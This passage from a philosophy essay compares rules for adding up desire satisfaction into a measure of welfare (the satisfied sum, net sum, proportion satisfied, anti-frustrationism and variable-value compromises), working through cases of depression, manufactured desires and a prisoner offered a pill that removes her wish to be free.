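Other patients are harder to describe in this way. Spaid (2020) holds that people with clinical depression desire almost nothing, and gives the example of Jane, who understands that treatment would restore her desires and joys but refuses it because she thinks nothing is worth doing. Mariqueo-Russell replies that someone truly indifferent would not bother to refuse, so Jane may have a self-destructive desire that frustrates her others. This seems weak evidence that she has many strong desires. She might refuse because treatment takes effort and she sees no reason to make any. Mariqueo-Russell grants that depression sometimes does eliminate desires, but considers that effect harmless and attributes the harm to the desires that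 remain. Anna has only one desire left and it is satisfied, so she suffers no harm of this kind.

Yu (2025), in *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire*, argues that the problem arises only in affectless depression, in which a person has no feelings at all. This is plausible if feeling wretched involves wanting the feeling to stop. If Mark's desire to watch videos has strength 1 and his desire to be rid of his misery has strength 5, P is 1/6 instead of 1. One objection is that some depressed people get used to their low mood and stop minding it, though it is unclear whether a mood that someone doesn't mind at all is still misery.

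Yu argues that even people like Frankl's prisoners plausibly keep dispositional desires, which are dispositions to act or feel in certain ways, and that depression masks these desires by preventing the dispositions from showing. A prisoner may still be disposed to feel joy at the thought of his family, even if the thought doesn't move him in his present state. If he has 40 masked desires and all are frustrated, P is 0 and N is −40. Freeing him would satisfy some of them. The proposal also distinguishes Mark from Eve, since Mark would presumably enjoy tennis again if his depression lifted, while Eve has no masked taste for sports cars.

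Tully had already considered masking and rejected it. He imagines that mild depression has masked his desire for lasagna, his favourite food, and that a friend cooks it for him. He can taste it but gets no pleasure from it. If satisfying masked desires were good for people, the meal should benefit him at least a little, and he thinks it does not. Mariqueo-Russell does not endorse masking as a general account but has a good reply. Tully may have wanted all along to enjoy lasagna, in which case the joyless meal frustrates his desire.

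Most of the desires seem to return when people recover, which is also some evidence that they persist, since it would be surprising if each had to form again from nothing. Tully replies that many don't return and that recovery is slow enough for people to rebuild them. The evidence probably favours Yu for ordinary episodes of depression, but it doesn't help with a person whose brain damage has destroyed whatever the dispositions depended on. Tully compares her to a vase whose material has changed so that it can no longer shatter, and she looks as badly off as the others.

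The remaining replies are weaker. One is that a depressed person may want her old desires back, and this second-order desire is frustrated. But Tully points out that animals can become depressed too, and they presumably have no desires about their desires. Appealing to what a fully informed version of the prisoner would want also fails, because information alone does not produce desires in someone who has none. Counting past desires would supply some, but it would also let abandoned desires affect welfare. Tully supposes that he once wanted to be an astronaut and has long since stopped caring. It seems plain to him that not being one makes him no worse off today. Counting such desires would also make it pointless to follow Epicurus's advice, since a desire could go on harming a person after he had given it up.

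In *Pain, Depression, and Goal-Fulfillment Theories of Ill-Being*, Tiberius and DeYoung (2022) defend a related theory based on goals instead of desires. They argue that, with a realistic psychology, the theory can accommodate the badness of pain and similar conditions. If people's goals outlast their interest in pursuing them, a goal theorist could treat depression much as Yu does.

### Does the sum break faith with subjectivism?

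If some depressed people have lost their desires, S explains their loss better than P does. The paper that introduced Mark contains an argument that this explanation is unavailable to subjectivists. The argument relies on the Resonance Constraint, the principle that something can be good for a person only if she has a favourable attitude towards it. Peter Railton gave the classic reason for this principle, writing that a conception of someone's good would be "intolerably alienated" if it failed to engage him. A matching principle for harms holds that something can be bad for a person only if she is averse to it or wants its opposite.

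On S, losing his satisfied desire for tennis makes Mark worse off, even though he no longer wants to play and need not mind having lost the desire. Likewise, S implies that one of Frankl's prisoners would benefit from acquiring desires he has no wish to acquire. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, explains why this is uncomfortable. If gaining new satisfied desires is good for people whether or not they want to gain them, desire satisfaction starts to look like an item on an objective list.

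This point against the sum also counts against P. When Will loses his nine frustrated desires, P rises from 0.85 to 1 whether or not he wanted to lose them. The same objection applies to the Epicurean Intuition, which holds that losing a frustrated desire can benefit a person directly. If every change that makes someone better off must be a change she favours, then the intuition is false and P is no more subjectivist than S.

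A narrower reading of the constraint avoids this. It applies the constraint only to the basic goods that make up a person's welfare, and a game of tennis is such a good for Mark only while he wants to play. S meets the constraint on this reading because it never counts anything a person does not want. Comparing Mark's life with and without the desire is a further step, and he need not have an attitude towards the difference. His depression harms him by depriving him of goods he would otherwise have had, which is roughly how death harms people on the usual account Dietz describes. Dietz finds it plausible that a life in which someone cares about almost nothing is seriously lacking, and deprivation explains that. It doesn't explain why Mark's condition should seem bad in itself, since he merely has less of what is good when satisfied desires are added up.

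## What the rules say about gaining, losing and manufacturing desires

People can lose desires without choosing to, as happens in depression, or change them deliberately, by cultivating a taste or training themselves out of one. Any rule for combining desires has implications for which deliberate changes are worth making.

A fourth rule belongs in this comparison because it ranks such changes very differently from the other three. According to anti-frustrationism, frustrated desires make a life worse and satisfied ones only avoid that loss. A person's score is minus the total strength of her frustrated desires, which is S − D. Someone who has everything she wants scores 0, and so does someone who wants nothing. (The net sum N is this score plus S.)

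### The moral ledger

Fehige (1998) argues in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* that, other things equal, having a satisfied preference is no better than not having the preference. In one of his examples, someone paints a tree near the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her want the tree to be red. This hardly seems to do Kate any good.

In *Taking Life*, Singer (2011) reaches a similar view in reply to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who had asked why new preferences created to replace someone's desire to live can't outweigh that desire, if other people's preferences can. Singer answers that satisfying an existing preference is good, but that creating a preference and then satisfying it is a package we have to judge separately. People walk before a good dinner to work up an appetite because they expect to enjoy the meal more, but they don't make themselves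 thirsty just because there is plenty of water. He concludes that the package is neither good nor bad in itself. He compares a new unsatisfied preference to a debit in a moral ledger, which satisfying the preference merely cancels.

The ledger explains why many people think it wrong to create a child who will be miserable but not obligatory to create one who will be happy. But everyone dies with some desires unsatisfied, so by this accounting every life leaves a debit, and it would have been better if none of us had been born. Singer calls this a serious objection. He thinks a universe of people living rich but imperfect lives is obviously better than one without sentient life, and to justify this he adds a second kind of value that does not depend on preferences. Fehige instead accepts the pessimistic conclusion.

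According to Hemmerich, Singer once proposed another repair, which adds a constant L to everyone's score. If L is 20, Omar, with his 10 frustrated desires, scores 10 instead of −10. Singer concedes that this looks ad hoc. Adding L also can't change how the rule ranks two versions of one life, because both scores rise by the same amount.

Depression is as awkward for anti-frustrationism as for P. Anna's illness raises her score from −10 to 0 because it removes her ten frustrated desires. Frankl's prisoners, who have no score on P, also get 0, the best possible score.

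### Ninety new desires

Suppose a woman has 10 desires of strength 1, and 5 are satisfied. Overnight she forms 90 more of the same strength, all for things that are already the case. The table compares this with a night in which she forms no new desires but gets the 5 things she lacks.

| | Satisfied | Stock | S | N | P | Anti-frustrationism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 | −5 |
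| Acquires 90 satisfied desires | 95 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 0.95 | −5 |
| Gets the five things she lacks | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0 |

On N, the new desires do her nine times as much good as getting everything she wanted, and on S, eighteen times as much.

P ranks the two nights the other way round, and more manufactured desires would not reverse this, since P can't reach 1 while any of her desires is frustrated. But manufactured desires can raise P more than a modest alternative would. Getting just one of the five things would raise P to 0.6, while three manufactured desires would raise it to 8/13, about 0.62. Someone with only 1 of 10 desires satisfied could reach 0.99 by acquiring 890 more that were already satisfied. The same arithmetic would apply to artificial minds built with easily satisfied preferences.

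### Trivially satisfied desires

A person can acquire desires like these. Hemmerich calls a desire trivially satisfied if it is already satisfied when the person forms it, and he has had at least one. At school a friend told him about Euler's identity, e^(iπ) + 1 = 0, and he wanted it to be true because it was beautiful, and it already was true. He later learned the proof and still has the desire.

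Hemmerich's main example is Gertrude, who turns 80 and forms a desire to live to more than 70, then to more than 65, 60 and 55. If 9 of her 10 earlier desires were satisfied, the four new ones raise S from 9 to 13, N from 8 to 12 and P from 0.9 to about 0.93. Only the anti-frustrationist score does not change. Hemmerich thinks it absurd to say that Gertrude's life gets better each time she forms one of these desires.

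Desire theorists often count only some desires, but Gertrude's desire passes most of the usual tests. She would still have it if she were fully informed, since she knows how old she is. It concerns her own life, unlike a desire that 1 + 1 equal 2. Plenty of people want a long life for its own sake, and she could give a reason for wanting one, as Donald Bruckner requires before a strange desire counts.

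Heathwood's distinction between attraction and a mere disposition to act works better. Fred Feldman described someone who gains a desire not to be eaten by a dinosaur. According to Hemmerich, Heathwood replies that this desire is only a disposition, so it doesn't count. Hemmerich responds that Euler's identity did appeal to him, and that it is unclear what being disposed to make it true would mean.

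That answer seems right about Euler's identity, but it leaves some doubt about whether Gertrude desires to have passed 70. Hemmerich stipulates that she does not feel grateful or glad about it, because such feelings might be good for her in themselves. But the less she feels, the less clear it is that having passed 70 attracts her at all. If it does attract her, it is less absurd that she has gained a little. Hemmerich can point out that people often want things, such as sleep, without feeling anything in particular, so the restriction weakens his example but does not refute it.

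Excluding trivially satisfied desires by stipulation works badly. Suppose Dorothy forms a strong desire to live past 50. The desire counts if she forms it a second before her fiftieth birthday, but not if she forms it at the moment she turns 50. A theorist could remove this difference by also excluding desires that are almost certain to come true without anyone trying to satisfy them. But then a woman who wants to see her friend benefits if they arrange to have coffee, and does not benefit if they happen to be on the same train and meet as they get off. Excluding every desire that is almost certain to come true would treat the two meetings alike, but it would also imply that nobody benefits from a favourite lunch they were sure to get.

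Another reply is that people are averse to having trivial desires. Hemmerich doubts that many are, and enough trivial desires would outweigh the aversion anyway. Living past 70 entails living past 65, but entailment alone is not a good reason to discard Gertrude's later desires. Hemmerich gives the example of Halima, who is adopting a girl called Irene. Halima wants to care for Irene as her child, and she has always wanted to be a mother. Satisfying the first desire entails satisfying the second, yet both seem to count. Even so, Gertrude's series looks much more like one desire split into several than Halima's pair does, and a sensible way of counting desires might merge it, though that would still leave the first desire in the series.

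A desire theorist could accept the result, as some accept that counting blades of grass is good for a man who wants to count them. Hemmerich points out that this result is harder to accept. The grass-counter is a strange and perhaps imaginary person, whereas the new claim applies to everyone. You would be better off, other things equal, if you came to want 396 and 575 to add up to 971. S and N put no upper limit on the possible gain from such desires. On P, a person already at 0.9 can gain at most 0.1, so the objection damages P less when a life is going well.

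Denying that new satisfied desires are good for people also creates a problem. Anna's one desire is already satisfied, so Hemmerich argues that nothing can help her if new satisfied desires can't. This argument works only if her old desires are really gone. If her depression only masks them, satisfying them would help her on all four rules.

### Addiction and global desires

Kate and Gertrude acquire desires for things that are already true. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes a manufactured desire that must be satisfied again every day. He imagines injecting you with a drug that makes you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. You will always have an ample supply of the drug. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, but going without an injection for more than an hour would hurt.

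Suppose the morning desire has strength 10, and you also have a desire of strength 2 not to be an addict, which was satisfied until Parfit made you one. On a given day, the addiction raises S by 8 and N by 6, and lowers the anti-frustrationist score by 2. P rises if it was below 0.8 and falls if it was above, so by that measure the addiction is good for people whose lives are going moderately well and bad for those who have nearly everything they want. Parfit thinks the addiction does not benefit you at all.

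Parfit considers ignoring desires that a person would prefer not to have, but this would be a mistake, because someone in great pain strongly desires not to be in that state and would prefer not to have that desire, yet that desire must count if the pain is to be bad for her. He therefore prefers a theory that counts only global desires, which are about a person's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to be an addict, and you took the cravings you would have each morning into account when you formed that preference, so the theory can leave those cravings out.

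Heathwood finds the idea of a global desire obscure. A person who wants this morning's injection can consider the injection as a whole, just as she can consider her addiction as a whole, so it is unclear why only the desire about her addiction is global. Parfit's early hope of becoming a philosopher was also not about his whole life. Appealing to global desires doesn't help with Gertrude's case either, since wanting to live past 70 is about as global as a desire can be.

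Heathwood also doubts that the case is possible as described. You strongly want the injection, know you are getting it and still want it while you get it, yet you are supposed to feel no pleasure. Parfit himself held that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. If the injections are pleasant and harmless, they are much like the morning coffee that someone craves and always gets. Your wish not to be addicted would then resemble an aversion to innocent pleasures left over from a severe religious upbringing.

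This is a good reply to Parfit's case, but it works by adding pleasure, so it leaves open whether a manufactured desire does any good without pleasure. Suppose Kate never learns what colour the tree is. She gets no pleasure from it, but on the standard view her desire is still satisfied. A theorist can deny that her satisfied desire counts only by requiring, as Heathwood does, that a person believe she has got what she wants.

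In his second argument for global desires, Parfit compares fifty wonderful years with an indefinitely long life that contains a few small pleasures a day. The long life has the greater sum if it lasts long enough, but he thinks the fifty years would be better and that he would globally prefer them whichever life he led. Heathwood replies that the long life would then also contain a constant wish to be living the short one. A summing theory counts this wish as frustrated every day, which could easily make the total negative. The long life can have the greater sum only if Parfit has no such wish while living it, but then it doesn't frustrate any global desire of his either.

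### The desire machine

In *The Desire Machine*, Forrester (2024) imagines an extreme case of manufactured desires, in which a machine uses minor neurosurgery to make you want everything that actually happens. You approve of the world as it is, so you lose any motive to change it and become lethargic. Forrester thinks it clear that entering the machine would not be good for you.

All four rules imply that it would be. S and N become enormous, P reaches 1, and the anti-frustrationist score reaches 0, its maximum. An anti-frustrationist can be indifferent to all the new desires, but the machine also removes the frustrated ones.

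One response is that a change of desires is rational only if it makes them more coherent, as when someone stops wanting something she knows to be impossible. Entering the machine would change your desires far too abruptly to count as developing them coherently. *The Desire Machine* gives three reasons to doubt this response. First, beliefs become more coherent in response to observations, and desires have no obvious equivalent of observations. Second, growing up also changes a five-year-old's desires too much to be a coherent extension of them, yet nothing is wrong with growing up. Third, the response could show at most that you ought not to enter the machine, but the more troubling implication is that you would be better off inside.

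Forrester proposes instead to weight satisfied desires by how fitting they are, meaning how desirable their objects are. If fᵢ is the fittingness of a desire, and we keep strength and partial satisfaction, a person's welfare is

f₁d₁s₁ + f₂d₂s₂ + … + fₙdₙsₙ

Inside the machine you want every injustice that occurs, and desires for injustice have little or no weight. Forrester grants that this abandons pure subjectivism, because the weights do not depend on what the person actually wants. They can still differ between individuals, since it is fitting for Forrester's dog to want dog food but not for Forrester. The theory keeps much of its original appeal, because something a person does not want adds nothing to her score, however desirable it is.

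But the weighted sum may not be lower inside the machine. If no weight is negative, gaining a satisfied desire can't reduce the sum, so it falls only if you lose enough satisfied desires that were fitting. Lethargy would make you lose some of these, such as a desire to finish a book that you would otherwise have finished. But the machine would also make you want every recovery from illness and every reconciliation that actually happens, and these are desirable. Forrester's verdict seems to require either negative weights for desires like wanting injustice, or a restriction to desires about your own life.

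The effect on P depends largely on where the weights go. If they appear in both the numerator and the denominator, P is still 1 for someone whose desires are all satisfied. If they appear only in the numerator, her score is the average fittingness of her desires, weighted by strength, and the machine would probably lower it. Neither version helps much with the cases of Gertrude and Euler's identity, since a long life and a beautiful theorem are good things to want.

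### Escaping or ceasing to mind

Removing a desire raises the opposite problem. Hemmerich describes a prisoner, Beth, who strongly wants to be free. If she tried to escape through a secret tunnel, she would probably succeed. A fellow inmate also offers her a pill that would certainly and permanently remove her desire to be free. Her other desires would be about equally frustrated in prison and outside.

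Suppose Beth has eight satisfied desires, one frustrated desire that has nothing to do with prison, and the desire to be free, all of strength 1.

| | Satisfied | Stock | S | N | P | Anti-frustrationism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays and still wants to be free | 8 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0.80 | −2 |
| Takes the pill | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0.89 | −1 |
| Escapes | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0.90 | −1 |

If a failed attempt leaves her as she was, and she wants to maximize her expected welfare, whether she should try to escape or take the pill depends on her chance of success, p. On S, the pill adds nothing, so any chance of escape is better. On N, trying to escape has an expected welfare of 6 + 2p and the pill gives her 7, so she should try only if p is above 1/2. On P, the attempt has an expected welfare of 0.8 + 0.1p and the pill gives her 8/9, so p must be above 8/9. On anti-frustrationism, she should take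 the pill unless escape is certain, in which case the two are equally good.

Hemmerich considers the recommendation to take the pill absurd and says that none of the other rules implies it. That is true of S, and of N if "likely" means more likely than not. But P also favours the pill if Beth has a three in four chance of escaping, which most people would call likely.

On P, the threshold is what the pill adds to her score divided by what escaping adds. This equals S/(D − d), the proportion satisfied among her other desires. If Beth had everything else she wanted, only a certain escape would be as good as the pill on P, as on anti-frustrationism. If half her other desires were satisfied, an even chance of escape would be as good as the pill. It is odd that the case for attempting to escape should depend on how well the rest of her life is going. The strength of her desire to be free doesn't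 affect the threshold on any of the rules, because a stronger desire increases the value of escaping and the value of ceasing to care by the same factor.

Under a rule that subtracts only a fraction k of each frustrated desire, Beth should try to escape if her chance of succeeding is above k/(1 + k). The penalties that fitted the judgements about Will and Steve ranged from one ninth to 0.55, which puts the threshold between 10% and about 35%. This seems more reasonable than 50%, let alone 89%. A totalist who adds an equally strong aversion to being locked up gets the same threshold as N if the pill removes the aversion as well.

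### Making desires satisfied and making satisfied desires

As *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* points out, there seem to be two ways to make the world and a person's attitudes match. If Ann prefers an apple to a banana, we can give her the apple or make her prefer the banana. Preference utilitarians usually have the first in mind, but a rule that measures only the resulting match gives both the same score.

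In 1989 Brian Barry adapted a slogan from population ethics, in which some philosophers favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. He suggested that a desire theorist could likewise favour satisfying existing desires but be neutral about creating new satisfied ones. Dietz calls a theory proactive if it implies that acquiring new satisfied desires benefits a person, and reactive if it implies that she benefits only from the satisfaction of desires she already has. S and N are proactive, and so is P except for someone who already has everything she wants.

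Under the simplest reactive theory, an option's value depends only on the desires a person has before she chooses. The woman with 5 of 10 desires satisfied therefore gains nothing from acquiring 90 new ones. Beth's pill leaves 8 of her original 10 desires satisfied, so any chance of escape is better than the pill. Because the list of desires is fixed, D is the same in every option, so all four rules rank the options, including gambles, in the same order. Barry's distinction therefore answers the objections about manufacturing and removing desires equally well for every rule, so it gives no reason to prefer the sum or the proportion.

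It also conflicts with judgements that made the rules attractive. On this view, Will would gain nothing directly by giving up his nine hopeless desires, and Anna would gain nothing from regaining her interests. Dietz adds that it seems good for a friend to discover a dish or a hobby she will come to love. Death raises a similar difficulty. The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that an early death can be bad even on views of welfare that recognize only harms, if it frustrates preferences. But a newborn baby, or a teenager who never thinks about the future, has few preferences that death could frustrate, and most people think both would lose a great deal by dying.

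A theory of welfare also has to account for desires that a person does not have yet. Saving money is good for someone who will want it later, even if she doesn't care about it now. Dietz imagines that a hypnotist makes a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Once she wants the book, getting it is good for her. A bystander who foresees the hypnosis and orders the book in advance also benefits her. A reactive theory has to be consistent with both of these claims and still imply that the hypnotist doesn't benefit her by creating the desire.

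Anti-frustrationism manages this because the hypnosis creates a debit and the book cancels it. Dietz objects that the view is only superficially reactive. It treats frustration as bad whether or not the person cares about avoiding it, so it implies that Beth is as well off with the pill as with her freedom.

Another option is to judge all possible lives by the desires a person actually has. Heathwood tests this with a case in which a billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, and a drug that will make you want them all. The new life is worse by your actual desires. But if you accept, your actual desires change and the new life becomes the better one, so which life is better for you would depend on which one you chose. Heathwood concludes that the new life really would be better for you, though he would turn it down himself and doesn't think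 doing so would be irrational.

Dietz's most promising formulation excludes a desire only from the point of view of someone whose present choice determines whether it exists. The hypnotist therefore ignores the woman's desire for the book, while the bystander counts it. But then the woman's welfare has no single level, and the bystander must regard the hypnosis itself as a benefit to her. The formulation is also unclear about Beth, whose desire to be free would end if she took the pill. If that makes the desire depend on her choice, she has to ignore it, and then escaping does her no good either.

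Dale Dorsey keeps the theory of welfare proactive but applies the reactive idea to reasons for action. On his view, a person has self-interested reasons only to promote what she wants independently of the action she is considering. An athlete with Olympic ambitions therefore has no self-interested reason to take a pill that would make him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, even if it would give him a higher welfare score. Dietz finds this view unstable, because people who think the pill would be a tragedy presumably also think it would make the athlete worse off.

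None of these proposals applies to the comparison between Ines and Omar. They have different desires and neither is choosing between the two sets, so there is no shared list of desires to hold fixed.

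## Measures that combine quantity and proportion

The two sums give Bill a far higher score than Eve, while the proportion satisfied gives a depressed man with few desires the same score as her. A rule that gives some weight to quantity and some to proportion might avoid both results.

### A weighted mix

The philosophers who invented Bill and Eve considered the simplest such rule, which takes a weighted average of the satisfied sum and the proportion. If α is the weight on the sum, between 0 and 1, a person's score is

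αS + (1 − α)P

They objected, first, that the two parts are on different scales. S has no upper limit and P never exceeds 1, so S largely determines the score unless α is tiny. With equal weights, Will scores 25.9, Bill 25.5 and Eve 5.5. Will still ranks above Bill, although P was introduced partly to correct that ranking. Bill overtakes Will only if α is below 0.13, and Eve ties with Will only when α falls to about 0.004.

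Dividing S by a constant such as 50 before combining it with P amounts to choosing a smaller α. If we halve the unit of strength, every S doubles and every P stays the same, so a given α has no definite meaning until someone fixes the unit.

Their second objection was that the two intuitions favour different values of α. The Epicurean Intuition favours a low weight on the sum, and the intuition that depression is bad favours a high one. Suppose Mark, who is depressed, has only two desires left and both are satisfied. At the weight that gives Eve and Will equal scores, Mark's score is 97% of Eve's.

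Another fault of the mix is that it behaves like a proportion for people who want little and like a sum for people who want a lot, because a new desire changes P less when a person already has many but always adds the same amount to S. It should do the reverse, since the proportion is most misleading about people who want almost nothing, and the sum about people who want a lot.

### Satisfied desires first

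An anonymous referee suggested a lexicographic rule, under which the person with more satisfied desires is better off. If two people have the same number of satisfied desires, the one with fewer frustrated desires is better off.

This rule doesn't require choosing a weight, and it technically satisfies the Epicurean Intuition. If Will loses his nine frustrated desires, he still has 51 satisfied ones, so the tie-break makes him better off than before, though he already ranked above Bill. Steve, who has 11 satisfied desires and 20 frustrated ones, is the counterexample. He ranks above Eve, who has 10 satisfied, and he would still do so with 20 million frustrated desires. Adding up the strengths of desires instead of counting them makes the problem worse, because exact ties would almost never occur and so frustration would hardly ever affect the ranking.

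It works better to compare proportions first and use the satisfied sum to break ties. Bill then ranks first, followed by Eve, Will and Steve, which is sensible. But Mark also ranks above Will, and above anyone who has 999 of 1,000 desires satisfied. Whether we compare proportions or sums first, we get only a ranking. It doesn't measure how much better off Bill is than Eve, so we can't use it to decide who would gain more from help.

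### Dividing by a power of the stock

Since N = D(2P − 1), the net sum takes the proportion, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and multiplies it by the whole stock of desire. A compromise could multiply it by something that grows more slowly than the stock. The following family of rules is an illustration constructed for this comparison, not a proposal from the literature:

N/Dᵃ = D¹⁻ᵃ(2P − 1)

With a = 0 this is the net sum, and with a = 1 it is 2P − 1, which ranks people in the same order as P.

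| | Satisfied | Frustrated | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.8 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 50 | 0 | 50 | 7.1 | 2.19 | 1 |
| Will | 51 | 9 | 42 | 5.4 | 1.59 | 0.70 |
| Eve | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.58 | 1 |
| Mark | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.15 | 1 |
| Steve | 11 | 20 | −9 | −1.6 | −0.58 | −0.29 |

At a = 0.5, Bill scores a little over twice as much as Eve instead of five times as much, and Mark has less than half her score. This compromise still leaves Will well ahead of Eve. She matches him only when a is about 0.8, and Mark then has about 72% of her score. If Mark is to score no more than half as much as Eve, a can't exceed 0.57, and Will then scores at least one and a half times as much as she does.

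The family keeps some of the net sum's merits. For any a below 1, a new frustrated desire lowers the score even for someone who has nothing she wants, which does not happen on P. The score also approaches 0 as a person's desires fade away, whether they are satisfied or not, so we can give someone with no desires a score of 0 without the arbitrary choice that P requires. Changing the unit of strength multiplies everyone's score by the same factor, so rankings and ratios stay the same.

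It is less successful with new interests. Mira's move to a new city, where six of her ten new desires are satisfied, counts as an improvement only if a is below 0.32. Above 0.6, it ranks below staying put and losing the chess tournament. In general, a small new desire raises the score if it is satisfied to a degree above

½ + a(P − ½)

The exponent thus fixes how far the threshold lies from the net sum's ½ towards the proportion's P.

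The gap in scores between agents with very different numbers of desires narrows but doesn't close. If all their desires are satisfied, the net sum gives an agent with a million desires 10,000 times the score of an agent with a hundred. The ratio falls to 100 at a = 0.5 and to about 6.3 at a = 0.8. For any a below 1, an agent with enough desires can outscore another by any ratio.

### Capping the total

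A cap on each person's net sum would stop this. If the cap is 10, Bill, Will and Eve all score 10, and Mark scores 2. No measure in the previous family gives Eve the same score as Will and Mark only a fifth of that score.

However, the cap violates Better Satisfied than Frustrated, the one claim that desire theorists agree on. Will's uncapped net sum is 42, so he could lose 16 of the things he wants and has and still score 10. Getting the nine things he lacks would not raise his score either.

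Diminishing returns on the net sum would avoid this if each extra unit always added something. But any such rule still ranks people by their net sums, so Will stays above Eve, even if only by a small margin. To change that ranking, the returns must diminish with the number of desires a person has, while the proportion satisfied keeps its full effect.

### Variable-value views

Population ethics already has rules with this structure. Some philosophers have looked for a position between average utilitarianism and total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by the sum of people's welfare. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, started from the thought that an increase in population has more value when there are few people than when there are many. On the resulting "variable-value" views, the value of a population is

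average welfare × g(n)

where n is the number of people and g is a function that rises ever more slowly. As Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, put it, such views can be totalist for small populations but must become averagist for large ones, because g approaches an upper limit.

To apply this to a single life, we replace people with desires, average welfare with 2P − 1 and population size with the stock of desire. N/Dᵃ then has the right form, with g(D) = D¹⁻ᵃ, except that this function has no upper limit. The limit matters because of Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which is that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, note that multiplying average welfare by g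 avoids this conclusion if and only if g is bounded. In the counterpart for desires, a person has a vast number of desires, only 51% of them satisfied. On the net sum, she is better off than Eve once she has more than 500 desires. At a = 0.8 she still overtakes Eve, but only once she has more than 3.1 billion.

A simple bounded version, again only an illustration, is N/(D + c), where c is a fixed amount of desire. It gives the same result as adding c units of half-satisfied desire to each person's stock, calculating the proportion satisfied, and rescaling it to run from −1 to 1. It behaves like the net sum for people whose stock is small compared with c, and like the proportion for people whose stock is large. Someone with no desires scores 0.

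This measure does better than the power rule. Eve matches Will when c is about 5.6, and Mark then has only 41% of Eve's score, compared with 72% under the power rule. An agent with a million satisfied goals scores about 6% more than one with a hundred. The person who is 51% satisfied can never score more than 0.02, far below Eve's 0.64.

### What the compromise gives up

With c at 5.6, Mira's move to the city lowers her score from 0.51 to 0.39, while losing the tournament lowers it only to 0.42. The move gives her a higher score than losing the tournament only if c is above 10, and it raises her score only if c is above 30.

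Suppose a rule multiplies 2P − 1 by some function of the stock that never falls as the stock grows. For Eve to be at least as well off as Will, the function can be at most 1.43 times as large at 60 desires as at 10. For Mira's move to improve her life, it must be more than 1.6 times as large at 20 desires as at 10. No such function can meet both requirements, because it would have to be smaller at 60 desires than at 20, so any compromise of this form has to give up one of the judgements.

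The corresponding conflict in population ethics is well known. Bossert and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, a broad class of variable-value views can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only if they have two other unwelcome implications. Adding people whose lives are worth living can make a population worse, and adding people whose lives are not worth living can be better than adding people whose lives are. Mira's case has the structure of the second implication if each of her ten new desires is 60% satisfied, which leaves her totals unchanged, because one wholly frustrated desire is then better for her than ten that are more than half satisfied.

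This is less disturbing within a life than in a population, because Mira bears every harm and enjoys every benefit herself, whereas adding to a population brings miserable people into existence. Still, her case gives a better reason for choosing a rule than the comparison between Eve and Will, because it concerns two futures for one person and so doesn't depend on comparing the strengths of different people's desires. In *What should we do about future generations?*, Ng (1989) formulated a variable-value rule for populations, which he called Theory X′, but he found the Repugnant Conclusion compelling and preferred the total principle for impartial comparisons. The corresponding view about desires is to keep the net sum.

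A desire theorist who wants a compromise could instead set c a little above 30. Bill would then be about two and a half times as well off as Eve, Will nearly twice as well off, and Mark a quarter as well off. These scores are easier to accept than those given by either the net sum or the proportion. But with c that low, a new interest can still lower the score of someone who has more desires than Mira. Suppose a woman has 1,000 desires, 90% of them satisfied, and takes up an interest that adds a few more, 80% of them satisfied. Her score rises only if c is above 333. At that value Bill is again about four and a half times as well off as Eve, so the rule compares people like them almost as the net sum does.

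A theorem about populations explains why the problem returns. Tarsney and Thomas show that when a large number of people are unaffected by a choice, average and variable-value views rank the options much as a sum would if each added person's welfare were measured from the unaffected people's average. Likewise, if a person already has very many desires, a new one helps her only if it is satisfied more than her existing ones are on average. Raising c in a bounded rule can postpone this result but can't prevent it.

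These compromises also do little about manufactured desires. Hemmerich doubts that any new rule could avoid both rewarding trivial desires and leaving Anna beyond help. Both N/Dᵃ with a below 1 and N/(D + c) reward trivial desires. The woman with 5 of 10 desires satisfied still gains more from acquiring 90 satisfied desires than from getting the five things she lacks, unless a is above 0.95 under the first rule or c is below 1.25 under the second. A bounded rule such as N/(D + c) limits how much anyone can gain from added desires, since no score can exceed 1.

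### Choosing the parameter

The only values of the exponent a with an independent rationale are 0, which gives the net sum, and 1, which gives the proportion. Nothing in the idea of getting what one wants favours a value in between, such as 0.5 or 0.8. We could choose a by asking which value best fits our judgements about cases, as the comparisons above do, but those judgements support incompatible values.

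The constant c has the same problem. It is also an amount of desire, so whether 30 is large or small depends on the unit of strength and on how finely we divide desires. If we describe each of Bill's and Eve's desires as ten desires, each as strong as the original, and leave c at 30, Bill's advantage over Eve shrinks from a factor of 2.5 to about 1.2. To keep the original result, we would have to raise c to 300.

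Requiring the rule to be bounded doesn't narrow the choice much either. Tarsney and Thomas point out that variable-value views can agree with totalism as closely as we like for populations as large as we like. If c is a billion, N/(D + c) is still always below 1, but an agent with a million satisfied goals scores almost 10,000 times as much as an agent with a hundred. So a limit on the score prevents large amounts of desire from dominating comparisons only if c is small relative to those amounts, and we can judge that only if we can measure different agents' desires in a common unit.

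## Putting different agents on one scale

The comparisons between Bill and Eve assumed that a desire of strength 1 is as strong in him as it is in her. A sum across people has no definite value without some assumption of this kind. Suppose a policy would give Ines something she wants with strength 3 and take from Omar something he wants with strength 2. If their units are equal, the total rises by 1. But if Omar's unit is twice the size of hers, his loss is 4 of her units, and the total falls by 1. Whether the policy does more good than harm therefore depends on how the two units compare, and if there is no fact about that, the question has no answer.

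### What preferences leave open

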